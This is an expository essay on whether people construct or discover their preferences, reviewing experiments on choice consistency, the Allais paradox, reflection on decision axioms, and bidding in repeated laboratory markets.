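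In the other, 39 students made 12 choices for themselves, each among three microwaves, and rated all the microwaves afterwards. Their choices contradicted their ratings 60% of the time in the first six rounds and 49% in the last six. They also chose faster and became more confident about how much each feature mattered. Random choices would contradict the ratings about two-thirds of the time, so the students had made progress but were still far from a settled ordering.

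The measure of violations has a weakness in both experiments because it compares every choice with a rating made at the end. Even if a student's preferences had changed at random, her late choices would have matched that rating better than her early ones, because less time passed between them and the rating. Retesting the students a week later would have been a better check on stability.

Taken at face value, the improvement fits a preference that people build once and then keep. On this account, the students arrived without a rate of exchange between loudness and points, had to work one out to choose, and could then reuse it. Hoeffler and Ariely say that choosing may either reduce the need to construct preferences or make people construct them more consistently, and neither requires a preference that existed from the start. A defender of discovery can reply that each student had always disliked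 loud noise to a certain degree and was finding out how much. These results cannot decide between the two accounts, because Hoeffler and Ariely compared how consistent the groups were, not what they ended up preferring.

### Preferences that shift and fade

In other experiments, constructed preferences mostly faded. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, asked 28 students to imagine that they were about to graduate and waiting for a marketing job offer. The students rated job features, such as a private office or a long commute, from −5 to +5. They then received two imaginary offers. Splendor had a private office and an 18-minute commute, but paid $600 below the industry average and gave little vacation. Bonnie's Best paid $800 above the average and gave more vacation, but had a 35-minute commute and a cubicle. The students rated the same features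 again after choosing, and again a week later, after the experimenters had told them that both companies had moved out of state.

Simon and colleagues combined the ratings into a score that is zero when they favour neither job. The average score in favour of the job a student chose was 0.41 before she had heard of either offer, 0.95 just after she chose, and 0.10 a week later. Their explanation is that the features push a person towards one option, and as she starts to favour it, its good features look better and its bad ones less bad. This widens the gap between the options until she can choose with confidence.

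Ratings of importance did not recover as fully. On a scale from 0 to 8, the importance of the features that counted against the chosen job fell from 5.7 to 4.57 with the decision, and was only 4.75 a week later.

A second experiment, with 82 students and an additional pair of job offers, tested how quickly the shift fades. In three of the four groups of choosers, the lean returned to near its starting point within about 15 minutes. In the fourth group, those who chose Bonnie's Best, the lean towards it was 0.31 at the start and still 1.19 after the delay. Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. They point out that the shift had gone after a week in the first experiment, but only about 16 students chose Bonnie's Best there.

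The jobs were imaginary, and the questions changed slightly between ratings. Only the questions asked at the point of decision named the company, so a student may have minded the cubicle less because she was thinking of the salary that came with it. Simon and colleagues doubt that this could explain why the ratings of every feature moved in the predicted direction.

They also expect exceptions. They cite Hoeffler and Ariely's work to suggest that someone who meets unfamiliar features, such as a first-time parent comparing strollers, probably learns something that lasts. Salaries and commutes were presumably more familiar to students than the price of an unpleasant noise, which may be why the students' job preferences faded while the price they put on the noise seemed to settle.

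### Is there a coherent preference underneath?

The ratings' return to their starting point seems to support Simonson, because something appears to have stayed the same while the decision changed them. But a steady starting point need not be a coherent set of preferences. In their 2016 paper on the inner rational agent, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue that nothing in psychology guarantees that a person has coherent preferences beneath her mistakes.

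In Lichtenstein and Slovic's account of pricing, people start from a bet's prize and adjust downwards. This process produces the price, and the account contains no separate, true price for it to distort. An economist who "corrects" for the starting point therefore has no reason to expect an accurate price to emerge.

The best reply is that we can use evidence to judge whether a person has a coherent preference on some question, without needing a guarantee. Simon and colleagues provide a little of that evidence. On average, their students' early ratings already leaned towards the job the students would later choose, and the decision amplified that lean rather than reversing it. Likewise, a child can like sweet things, and that liking can influence her choices, even if no theory of rational choice guarantees it.

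This reply works for some preferences, but it does not restore the full ordering that standard theory assumes. The early lean of 0.41 was small compared with the variation between students (a standard deviation of 1.34), so some of them probably leaned the other way at first. A person may also have firm dispositions towards money, leisure and a short commute without having a fixed rate at which she would trade one for another. Infante and colleagues can accept that she has these dispositions and still deny that they determine a single ranking of jobs.

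### Predicting an answer and learning from it

A stable answer can be enough for prediction, whether it was constructed or discovered. An AI system with a ten-year record of the first road-safety official choosing X can predict that she will choose it again, and the prediction will be right as long as the ministry keeps presenting the options side by side.

The system needs to check more before it treats her choices as evidence of what she already valued. Her record seems to show that she values saving a life at no less than what X spends for each extra life saved. If the system used that figure to plan hospital spending, it would be relying on v, which in her case favoured Y. It would first have to check whether her answer stays the same when the question is asked differently, for example by having her fill in a missing cost. It should also avoid relying on what she says just after a decision,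 because the students in Simon and colleagues' study exaggerated the merits of a job just after choosing it. Asking how sure she is would be a poor substitute for these checks, because the most confident students in Hoeffler and Ariely's study were those who had practised only on easy choices.

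## Experiments on gambles: repetition, feedback and second thoughts

Experimenters can test whether an answer settles by asking the question again, or by showing people that two of their answers conflict and seeing which one they change. Gambles suit both methods because the prizes and odds can stay exactly the same each time. People also have less to discover about gambles than about pillows or licorice, because they already know what money is good for. A gambler can find out only how much risk she is willing to take, or how to think about odds.

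### The Allais paradox

Many of these experiments use a paradox that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck tested what economists call its common-ratio form by offering people the following two choices.

| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $10 for certain | 80% chance of $13.50, otherwise nothing |
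| Second choice | 25% chance of $10, otherwise nothing | 20% chance of $13.50, otherwise nothing |

The typical pattern is to take the certain $10 in the first choice and the chance of $13.50 in the second. Each answer looks sensible by itself, but together they contradict expected utility theory. Write u(x) for the value a person puts on x dollars, and set u(0) at zero. If she takes the certain $10, then

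u(10) > 0.8 × u(13.50)

Multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives

0.25 × u(10) > 0.2 × u(13.50)

This implies that she should take the safer gamble in the second choice too. No values of u fit taking the safer gamble in one choice and the riskier gamble in the other. Caution cannot explain this pattern, because a cautious person would take the safer gamble both times and a bold person would take the riskier one both times.

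The second choice is the same as the first, except that every chance of winning is divided by four. It is as if players had a three-in-four chance of getting nothing and otherwise faced the first choice. Under the axiom of independence, a person who prefers one gamble to another should still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Here the third "gamble" is getting nothing, so her preference should be the same in both choices.

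Prospect theory explains the pattern by probability weighting, in which people multiply the value of a prize by a weight w(p) that can differ from the probability p. A drop from certainty to 80% feels bigger than a drop from 25% to 20%, so w(0.8)/w(1) is smaller than w(0.2)/w(0.25). In expected utility theory the weights equal the probabilities, so both ratios are 0.8. If Plott is right, practice should lead people to treat the two drops alike.

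### Fifteen pairs of choices, with and without feedback

Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006), in *Data Van de Kuilen & Wakker (2006)*, list every choice that 52 people made in such an experiment. Each person answered 15 pairs of common-ratio choices. Half of them got feedback on how their gambles turned out, and the other half could learn only by thinking. Adding up the choices gives the following percentages, each based on 130 pairs (26 people answering five pairs each):

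| | First five pairs | Last five pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **With feedback** | | |
| Contradicted expected utility theory | 47% | 28% |
| Riskier gamble both times | 34% | 48% |
| Safer gamble both times | 19% | 23% |
| **Without feedback** | | |
| Contradicted expected utility theory | 63% | 67% |
| Riskier gamble both times | 21% | 19% |
| Safer gamble both times | 16% | 14% |

The people with feedback became much more consistent, and those without it did not. Each person's first and last five pairs also show this pattern. With feedback, 14 people contradicted themselves less often in the last five pairs and five did so more often. Without feedback, seven improved and 11 got worse.

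The groups were small and unequal from the start. In the first pair, when feedback could hardly have had any effect, 12 of the 26 people in one group and 18 of the 26 in the other made choices that contradicted the theory. The gap between the groups at the end therefore overstates the effect of feedback, and the change within each group is a better measure of that effect.

Seven people in the group without feedback gave the same contradictory answer in each of the last five pairs. Five of them took the safer gamble and then the riskier one every time, as Allais would have expected, and the other two did the reverse. Nobody in the feedback group settled on a contradictory answer. Thinking without feedback therefore made some people's answers stable without making them consistent.

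Van de Kuilen later ran a similar comparison with 62 people, this time estimating the weights they gave to probabilities. The weights moved significantly closer to the probabilities themselves among people who saw the outcome straight after each choice, but not among those who made the same repeated choices without seeing outcomes. He read this as support for Plott.

### Did feedback teach people to play the averages?

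Feedback might have taught these people a policy for repeated bets rather than their own taste for risk. In the pair from Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, the 80% chance of $13.50 is worth $10.80 on average, which is more than the certain $10. Someone who watches many such gambles play out may notice that the riskier one pays better in the long run and start choosing it every time. Her choices would then fit expected utility theory, because always taking the higher average is one way to obey it, but she might still prefer the certain $10 if she could play only once.

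If this is all that feedback does, the new consistency should come from people who take the riskier gamble both times, and most of it did. Between the first five pairs and the last five, contradictory answers in the feedback group fell by 24, while answers that were risky both times rose by 19 and answers that were safe both times rose by five. If the riskier gambles also paid more on average, as they usually do in common-ratio problems, choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff could account for a large part of the convergence.

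That explanation can't account for all of the results. Two people in the feedback group took the safer gamble in all 30 of their choices, and seven took it both times in the final pair. One man contradicted the theory in each of his first three pairs, choosing as Allais would have expected, but took the safer gamble every time in his last eight pairs. He became consistent by giving up the riskier gamble, even though it had the higher average payoff. The group as a whole shifted only modestly, taking the riskier gamble in 57% of its early choices and 63% of its late ones.

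Van de Kuilen's later result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either, because linear probability weights are compatible with both. A person who always chooses the gamble with the highest average payoff and a cautious person who obeys expected utility theory must both treat an 80% chance as an 80% chance. They differ in how much they value extra money.

### Learning without any feedback

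Never showing people an outcome is a cleaner way to rule out the averages. Dohmen and Gerasimou did this in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2025), with 308 people in Britain and Germany. They combined seven gambles with three possible prizes into 15 menus of two to four gambles each, and showed every menu five times. Participants could avoid or put off a choice at a small expected cost, so nobody had to invent a preference to finish the experiment.

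The participants became more consistent anyway. By the last round, 57.5% chose as if from a single ranking of the gambles, which economists call maximizing ordinal utility, and 40% met the stricter demands of expected utility theory. Both shares had nearly doubled since the first round. Participants also decided faster. The number who violated each principle that Dohmen and Gerasimou tested, including independence, fell over the rounds.

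This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which the group without feedback learned nothing. But the two experiments used rather different problems. Common-ratio problems often offer a choice between a certain prize and a risky one, and people may find certainty attractive however often they think about it. Dohmen and Gerasimou deliberately avoided such extremes. In their test of independence, both gambles in each pair had the same average payoff, and neither the prizes nor the probabilities were as lopsided as in the original paradox. Their sample was also about 12 times as large as the earlier group without feedback, so they could detect a much smaller improvement.

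Their results weaken the objection about averages, because people who never see an outcome can't learn from it which gamble pays better. But the results don't show what the participants did learn. Someone might gradually work out how she feels about risk, or tire of deliberating and adopt a rule such as "take the gamble with the best worst prize". Either would make her choices quicker and more orderly. Participants who learned to maximize utility scored higher on cognitive ability than those who never did, which suggests that the early inconsistencies came at least partly from the difficulty of the task. This difference doesn't show which kind of learning took place, however, because inventing a good rule takes ability, as does recognising a taste.

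Dohmen and Gerasimou point out that a person who likes two gambles equally may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without being inconsistent. When the analysis allowed for ties, about a quarter of the participants made choices consistent with a single ranking in all 75 decisions, and about half of these people were indifferent between at least two gambles. An experimenter who assumed that every choice expressed a strict preference would have counted some of their switches as errors.

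### Asking people which rules they want to obey

Repetition shows whether people's answers change, but not whether they regard the earlier ones as mistakes. Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory one of its standard foundations, gave answers that violated the theory when Allais presented him with the paradox. He changed his answer on reflection and wrote, in a passage Nielsen and Rehbeck quote, that he had "corrected an error".

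Their experiment asks whether other people would do the same. They first had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, consider 18 abstract rules for choosing between gambles, drawn as patterns of coloured circles. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to make that choice themselves. Any of these decisions could determine their pay. Six of the rules were standard axioms:

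- **Independence**, the axiom that the Allais pattern violates.
- **Transitivity**, under which preferences cannot run in a circle.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives**: someone who picks a gamble from a set of three should still pick it after one of the other two is removed.
- **Dominance** (in full, first-order stochastic dominance): a person should take a gamble that gives a better chance of reaching every prize level, or at least never a worse one.
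- **Branch independence**: if two gambles share a part, replacing that part in both should not change the choice.
- **Repetition**: someone who chooses one gamble over another should do so again. The economists call this consistency, but it is what test-retest agreement measures.

Another six rules were deliberately silly opposites of these. The opposite of transitivity, for example, said that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. The rest were meaningless distractors. Participants then chose among real gambles the experimenters had picked to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and the gambles they had chosen. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

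| Rule | Endorsed the rule | Changed gambles to fit it | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | about 85% | 47% | 13% | 37% |
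| All six opposites | 11% | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The last three columns give percentages of conflicts, not of people, and each row leaves out the few conflicts that ended in some other way. People who endorsed an axiom did not follow it more often. They violated it in 30% of the relevant gambles, compared with 24% for those who did not endorse it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation a mistake if the person would not keep it once she understood what the axiom and her choices implied. By that standard, nearly half of the conflicts in choices about gambles were mistakes. This supports Plott somewhat, because people rejected many of their inconsistent answers even though no one paid them to be consistent.

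The support is weaker for the Allais pattern itself. In the pair with the certain $10, 37 people who had endorsed independence then violated it. Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 11 of them changed their gambles to fit the axiom, four dropped the axiom, 21 left the conflict unresolved and one changed to a different violation.

#### What the revisions were about

The averages in the table hide large differences in what people had to correct. Of the 41 transitivity conflicts, 32 came from a list on which people chose between one gamble and guaranteed amounts from $14 to $16.50. Someone who takes $14.50 over the gamble but refuses $15 has probably slipped and would be glad to fix it. The other nine conflicts came from triples of gambles designed to produce circular preferences, and people resolved five of those by changing their choices. The high revision rate for transitivity therefore mostly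 shows that people correct slips on a price list.

To test repetition, the experimenters picked pairs of gambles that earlier participants had found nearly equal in value. When two gambles are about equally good, a person loses little by switching between them or by promising to stop.

The conflicts about irrelevant alternatives came mainly from decoys like those in the asymmetric dominance experiments. One pair offered a 40% chance of $6 or a 20% chance of $10. The decoy, a 20% chance of $7, was plainly worse than the 20% chance of $10 and could make that gamble look more attractive. When people saw that adding the decoy had changed their choice, they usually made the two answers agree. This shows that they didn't want the decoy to matter, but not which answer they had preferred all along, because they could make the answers agree by keeping either one, even the one the decoy produced. The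 same is true of every axiom that links one choice to another.

The dominance questions point in another direction. One of them offered these gambles:

| | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest prize | $1.25 (10%) | $1.25 (5%) |
| Middle prize | $9 (5%) | $1.50 (5%) |
| Highest prize | $9.75 (85%) | $9.75 (90%) |

B dominates A because, for any amount, it gives at least as good a chance of winning more than that. It also gives a smaller chance of the lowest prize and a larger chance of the highest. But someone who compares the gambles row by row sees A's $9 against B's $1.50 in the middle row and may well choose A. Of the 59 people who endorsed dominance and then chose A, 27 kept both the axiom and their choice even after an explanation, 11 dropped the axiom and 20 switched to B.

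Those 27 people probably did not follow the explanation or did not think the matter worth the effort. It is hard to believe that they preferred the worse gamble after careful thought. Fatigue may also have contributed, since participants left 31% of conflicts unchanged the first time an axiom came up and 40% the last time, although that difference could be due to chance. So people who keep a violation of independence, which is harder to grasp than dominance, have not necessarily considered the axiom and rejected it.

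### Checking the revisions axiom by axiom

People might also change their gambles simply because an experimenter has pointed out that they broke a rule. The silly opposites give a way to estimate this. Nobody has a good reason to obey them, so if people change their gambles to fit an opposite they endorsed, something other than its merits must be moving them. The rates varied a good deal:

| Opposite of | Endorsed it | Number of conflicts | Changed gambles to fit it |
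|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 12% | 42 | 14% |
| Transitivity | 11% | 22 | 0% |
| Independence | 14% | 29 | 24% |
| Branch independence | 15% | 8 | 25% |
| Dominance | 9% | 16 | 44% |
| Repetition | 5% | 7 | 43% |

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time. They corrected for the same person having contributed many conflicts, which the original tests had treated as independent. All six axioms were still far more popular than their opposites. But people revised their gambles significantly more often for the axiom than for its opposite in only two cases, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity.

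Bayle and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that people see violations of the other four axioms as mistakes. This is too strong for repetition. Only seven conflicts involved the opposite of that axiom, so, as they recognise, the comparison could hardly have detected a difference. The direct evidence is that people resolved 79% of their conflicts with the repetition axiom by changing a gamble and never dropped the axiom. The comparison groups for dominance and branch independence are also so small that a null result means little.

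The result for independence is better supported, because Nielsen and Rehbeck had also tested that axiom online with 500 people. Of these, 75% endorsed independence and 25% endorsed its opposite. When people's gambles conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they changed the gambles to fit it in 31% of cases, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. There were 471 conflicts of one kind and 216 of the other, enough to make the lack of a difference informative. Whatever led people to revise towards independence in that experiment was equally effective for a rule that makes no sense.

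The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People with below-average scores changed their gambles to fit independence in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those with above-average scores did the two about equally often, at 27% and 30%. If careful thought led people to accept independence, one would expect the higher scorers to be more likely to change their gambles to fit it. Dohmen and Gerasimou did find that more able people were more likely to learn to obey expected utility theory, but their experiment didn't give participants a rule they could simply defer to.

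Bayle and colleagues ran a preregistered online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 new participants. Those who had endorsed the axiom and violated it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is statistically significant, but 21% is far below the 78% in the original laboratory experiment. Of these participants, 51% endorsed the opposite rule, which tells people to switch to the gamble they had just turned down. Many of them can't have understood what they were agreeing to, and such inattention would hide some real second thoughts.

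### When people stand by their violations

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the original design favoured the axioms, for three reasons. A standard axiom looks better next to a silly opposite than it would by itself. Bare lists of prizes and chances give people no reason to break a rule. People could revise a violation only if they had already endorsed the axiom, which excluded those most likely to reject it.

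So they dropped the opposites, let participants revisit every choice, and showed the gambles in a way that made regret easy to imagine. One number between 1 and 100 decided the outcome of both gambles in a pair. In the following example, each column is a range of numbers with the chance shown at the top:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

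Gamble 1 dominates Gamble 2. Both offer a 20% chance of €30, but Gamble 1 has a 42% chance of paying €9 and a 38% chance of paying nothing, while Gamble 2 reverses those two chances. But if the number falls in the last column, someone who chose Gamble 1 gets nothing and knows that she could have had €30. A person who dreads that regret has a reason to choose Gamble 2 despite its worse odds.

The main results come from 237 participants in Bonn and cover four axioms. One of them, equivalence, requires people to treat two gambles alike if both give the same prizes with the same chances, even if the prizes fall on different numbers. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and choosing in line with it, and intentional if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. Other combinations were too ambiguous to count.

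| Axiom | Endorsed at the start | Violated at least once | Intentional, as a share of clear violations | Same share among initial endorsers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 83% | 52% | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 68% | 28% | 73% | 43% |
| Equivalence | 54% | 40% | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 40% | 40% | 91% | 63% |

Across all four axioms, about 70% of the clear violations were intentional, which nearly reverses the earlier finding. The last column shows that excluding people who had not endorsed an axiom at the start, as the original analysis did, lowers the intentional share by about 30 percentage points in each case.

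The new way of counting has its own bias. A participant had to go back and change a gamble to register a mistake, but she could register an intentional violation by declining the axiom at the start, violating it and then changing nothing. She might also decline an axiom she agrees with because she prefers to make her own choices, perhaps expecting to follow it anyway. Herweg and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue could explain some of their result, but they point out that people had changed their minds about the axiom during the experiment in 29% of the intentional cases, against 3% of the mistakes. Those 29% look like considered rejections. The other 71% could be too, but a participant who clicked through the last part without reading it would have produced the same record.

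They also showed the gambles to another 112 people as plain lists, without matching up the outcomes. Nobody violated dominance in that format, because listing the prizes in order made the better gamble obvious. For the other three axioms, between 71% and 87% of the clear violations were still intentional. The plain lists no longer drew attention to regret, so regret can't be the whole reason people kept these violations.

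#### Arguments for and against independence

Herweg and colleagues contrast this approach with two experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, who gave people an argument about the specific choices they had just made. Humphrey and Kruse were following Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who did the same in 1974 with 29 people and imaginary money. The axiom at issue was Savage's sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence. It says that outcomes common to both gambles should not affect the choice.

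In the first of the two newer experiments, 147 people made a pair of Allais choices for real money. Those who had violated the principle then read an argument for obeying it, those who had obeyed it read Allais's case for breaking it, and everyone chose again. The violation rate was about 41% both before and after the reading, but many people had switched. Of the 60 who read the argument for the principle, 32 switched to obeying it, and of the 87 who read Allais's case, 31 switched to the pattern he had defended.

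Some of these people may have discovered that they agreed with Savage all along, and others that they agreed with Allais. It is equally possible that each argument persuaded many of its readers. Since people read only the argument against their own earlier choices, the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Either way, reflection did not lead people to agree about independence, and it did not eliminate the paradox. Before people read the arguments, violations were about equally common in both directions, whereas afterwards 50 of the 61 violations were in the direction Allais had predicted.

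Nielsen and Rehbeck, like Herweg and colleagues, describe a survey by Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball in which people did, on average, revise their choices in the direction that independence requires. The survey asked people to make investment choices for retirement. Some versions of a choice gave the overall chances of each result, and others broke the same investment into stages, much like the lottery official's draw before the first Allais choice. The researchers then showed people their conflicting answers side by side and let them reconsider.

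The participants never saw an axiom, so they were not deferring to an official-looking rule. Unlike the others, they could also see that two descriptions led to the same results. This suggests that some people violate independence because they don't recognise that the two choices are related. But the researchers had drawn attention to the conflict, so a participant could reasonably have guessed that the researchers regarded it as a problem.

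### How much of this could be pressure?

Pressure from the experimenter could explain much of the revision, but it cannot explain why people endorse the axioms. In the original laboratory, people endorsed about 85% of the axioms and 11% of the opposites, although the experimenters had presented both in the same way. The fairest comparison for revisions is among people who had endorsed both an axiom and its opposite, because they then faced both kinds of conflict. They changed their gambles to fit the axiom in 40% of conflicts and to fit the opposite in 19%. If the 19% measures how far people will go along with any rule they have agreed to, that tendency could account for nearly half of the 40%.

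Benjamin and his co-authors think that the opposites do not capture all of the pressure on participants. They argue, in a passage that Herweg and colleagues quote, that the design pushed participants towards the axioms while "eliminating an effect in the opposite direction". A sensible-looking rule can seem like the correct answer to a test, and a comparison with silly rules can't detect this pressure because silly rules don't seem correct. Humphrey and Kruse used more evenly matched arguments, with a respectable case for each side.

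The amount of revision that remains after allowing for pressure depends on the axiom. It is greatest for irrelevant alternatives, where people in both the laboratory and the replication revised their choices to fit the axiom much more often than to fit its opposite. A fair number of people don't want a decoy to change their choice once they notice that it has. Reflection also seems to resolve inconsistent answers to a repeated choice, at least for gambles of nearly equal value, since people almost always accept that they should give the same answer twice.

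People mostly obey dominance when they can see which gamble is better. Almost everyone endorses the axiom, and in the Bonn experiment nobody violated it when a plain list made the better gamble obvious. When the layout hides the better gamble, a written explanation often fails to help, and when the layout makes regret vivid, some people knowingly choose the worse gamble. People also readily fix slips in transitivity on a price list, but in the Bonn experiment they stood by most of their clear violations in triples of gambles.

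Reflection does not settle whether people accept independence and branch independence. Some people revise their choices to fit these axioms, others reject the axioms, and many leave the conflict alone. The share in each group changes with the display, the argument and the way responses are counted. Expected utility theory adds these axioms to the requirement that a person have a ranking of gambles. Dohmen and Gerasimou found a similar gap between having a ranking and obeying the full theory. Even after five rounds, 57.5% of their participants made choices that fit a single ranking, but only 40% obeyed the full theory. Experience and second thoughts can therefore lead many people to consistent choices about risk, though often not to the expected utility preferences that Plott's allies were defending.

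## Laboratory markets: do bids settle on private values or on the price?

Plott's hypothesis was about markets from the start, and some of the best early evidence for it came from repeated auctions with the same participants. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to shrink over the rounds. Economists who favour discovery think people were learning what the good was worth to them, but their bids may instead have been moving towards the price that everyone saw after each round.

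### A bitter liquid and a fifth price

Coursey, Hovis and Schulze (1987), in *The Disparity Between Willingness to Accept and Willingness to Pay*, found a large gap between the two in the opening bids of such an auction. Participants first sampled sucrose octa-acetate, a safe but very bitter liquid. Hoffman and Spitzer (1993) describe the procedure in *Willingness to Pay vs. Willingness to Accept*. In the buying version, eight people bid to avoid holding an ounce of the liquid in their mouths for 20 seconds. The four highest bidders avoided it, and each paid the fifth-highest bid. In the selling version, people named the payment they would need to taste the liquid. The four lowest bidders tasted it, and each received the fifth-lowest bid.

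As in the second-price auction for a mug, a person's bid determines whether she trades but not the price, so she does best to bid her true value.

When the same people answered hypothetical questions, their average selling price was between $7 and $15 and their average buying price between $3 and $4.50. In the auctions, sellers again began far above buyers, but by the tenth round their average had fallen to about $4, statistically indistinguishable from the buyers' average. The buyers' average was the same in the auctions as in the hypothetical questions. Coursey and his co-authors concluded that people's true buying and selling prices are equal. It was natural to call this discovery, because nearly all the change was in the prices of the sellers, who seemed to have learned that their habit of asking for too much didn't work.

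Hoffman and Spitzer are not convinced. They report that Robin Gregory and Lita Furby reanalysed the data without a few very unusual bids and found a significant gap of about $1 even in the last round. Gregory and Furby also doubted that participants understood why they should bid honestly. If participants didn't understand, their bids may have converged for strategic reasons without revealing anyone's values.

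Other experimenters had tested whether auctions of this kind reveal values. They auctioned coupons and told each participant the fixed sum for which she could redeem one. In fifth-price auctions, some people with high redemption values bid above them, and people with low redemption values generally bid below them. Their bids differed from their values even though they had no tastes to discover.

### How a price could shape a bid

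Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003), in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, put forward the rival explanation, the shaping hypothesis, on which people's preferences adjust in response to market prices. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, gives a simple version of it:

bid today = last bid + θ × (last price − last bid)

θ is the share of the gap between her bid and the price that a person closes each round. At zero she ignores the price, and at one she copies it. Suppose θ is 0.5 and a woman first asks for 50 pence to taste an unpleasant drink. Her later bids depend on the market she happens to have joined:

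| Round | Her bid if the price is always 30 | Her bid if the price is always 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 70 |
| 3 | 35 | 80 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 85 |
| 5 | 31.25 | 87.5 |
| 6 | 30.6 | 88.75 |

In either market, her bid changes a lot at first and then hardly at all, as it would if she were discovering her own value. An experimenter would conclude that avoiding the drink is worth about 30 pence to her from the middle column alone, and about 90 pence from the right-hand column alone.

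A seller's bids moving towards the market price would not prove that the market is shaping her preferences. Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) point out in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* that people who are correcting mistakes also move that way. Suppose a seller would accept 50 but asks for 80. If the price is 60, she misses a good trade, and lowering her bid then brings it closer to both her value and the price.

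Tufano separates the explanations by comparing many markets. If an experimenter assigns people to markets at random, average tastes should differ between markets only by chance. People may ask for too much at first, but they should do so to the same extent in every market. Discovery therefore should not make the markets diverge, whereas shaping can move the bids in each market towards that market's price.

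### Thirty-two markets for a vinegar drink

Tufano ran this comparison with 200 students at the University of East Anglia. The drink was equal parts vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet soft drink, and everyone had to swallow a 30 ml sample before bidding. Each student then bid for six periods in one of 32 markets of five or seven people. In each period, the students saw 30 prices between 1 penny and £3 and ticked whether they would drink another 60 ml if paid that amount. A student's bid was the highest price she refused. The middle bid became the market price, and everyone who had bid less drank the mixture on the spot and received that price in cash at the end.

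In the first period, differences between markets accounted for 17.1% of the variation in bids, close to the roughly 15.6% that dividing 200 people at random among 32 groups would produce on average. By the sixth period the figure had risen to 56.7%, because the variation within markets fell by more than half and the variation between them roughly tripled.

Discovery can explain why bids within each market grew closer together, since people who make fewer mistakes give less scattered bids, but it can't easily explain why the markets grew further apart. Students who should have had the same tastes on average ended up demanding quite different payments for the same drink, depending on who else was in their market.

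The experimenters wrote all the bids on a blackboard in order, so the students may have been following one another's bids as much as the price. Tufano links his result to research on conformity. The students may also have learned how others in their room were playing the auction and adjusted their strategy, while their dislike of the drink stayed the same. Either way, the final bids did not measure a value independent of the market.

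Tufano tried to start the markets at different prices by first asking the students whether they would drink the mixture again for 5 pence, 25 pence or £1.25. These figures had no significant effect on their bids, so the markets started with only chance differences. He argues that this made shaping harder to detect, which makes the drift more striking. But it also means that the prices came from the students' own bids, so the experiment does not show how a market would respond to a price chosen by the experimenter.

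Tufano also estimated θ at 0.771, which would mean that students closed about three-quarters of the gap to the last price each period. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between markets, because random variation alone can produce a high θ. For example, a woman might always value the drink at 50 pence but bid randomly around that value, while the price stays at 60. After a bid of 40, her next bid will on average be 10 higher, and after a bid of 55, it will on average be 5 lower. Each extra penny between her bid and the price therefore goes with an average change in her next bid that is a penny higher. Because Tufano's regression includes a separate baseline for each person, it would produce a θ of about 1 for this woman even though she ignores the price.

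### When bids did not follow the price

Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, ran two experiments on preference reversals in repeated auctions for gambles. They found little support for shaping, the idea that people move their bids towards past prices, but strong support for the idea that people cut their bids after a bad outcome.

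This habit could look like discovery for a while. People start by overpricing the $ bet, which loses most of the time, so buyers are often disappointed and bid less. Braga and colleagues found that just enough market experience eliminated the usual reversals, but that the opposite reversal appeared with further experience. If people had been discovering their values, their bids should have stopped changing once they reached them. An experimenter who ended the auctions before the opposite reversal appeared would have found consistent preferences and wrongly attributed them to discovery.

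In an experiment published in 2010, Loomes and colleagues confirmed that the gap between buying and selling prices shrinks in repeated markets, but preference reversals persisted. They had argued that market discipline should work soonest on the prices that emerged from the auctions, but when they looked at those prices separately, their results cast doubt on it there too. The narrowing that Coursey and his co-authors saw therefore seems to be real, but it doesn't reliably predict how markets affect other anomalies.

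Isoni and colleagues found that prices influence bids for money gambles, not just for strange drinks that nobody knows how to value. Their 204 participants sold lotteries in repeated auctions, and nobody learned the outcome of a lottery until the end, so bad luck could not affect the bids. In one part of the experiment, before any trading, the researchers influenced what people expected the price to be, so any effect on the first round of bids could not have come from correcting mistakes.

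In another part, they arranged for some people to face prices so favourable that they sold every time, and for others to face prices so poor that they never sold. This was possible because nobody can sensibly value a lottery above its top prize or below its bottom one. These people had no costly errors to learn from, but they kept seeing a price, and their bids shifted substantially towards it. The researchers then put people with the same history into markets where mistakes did cost money. The effects of the earlier prices sometimes weakened but did not disappear.

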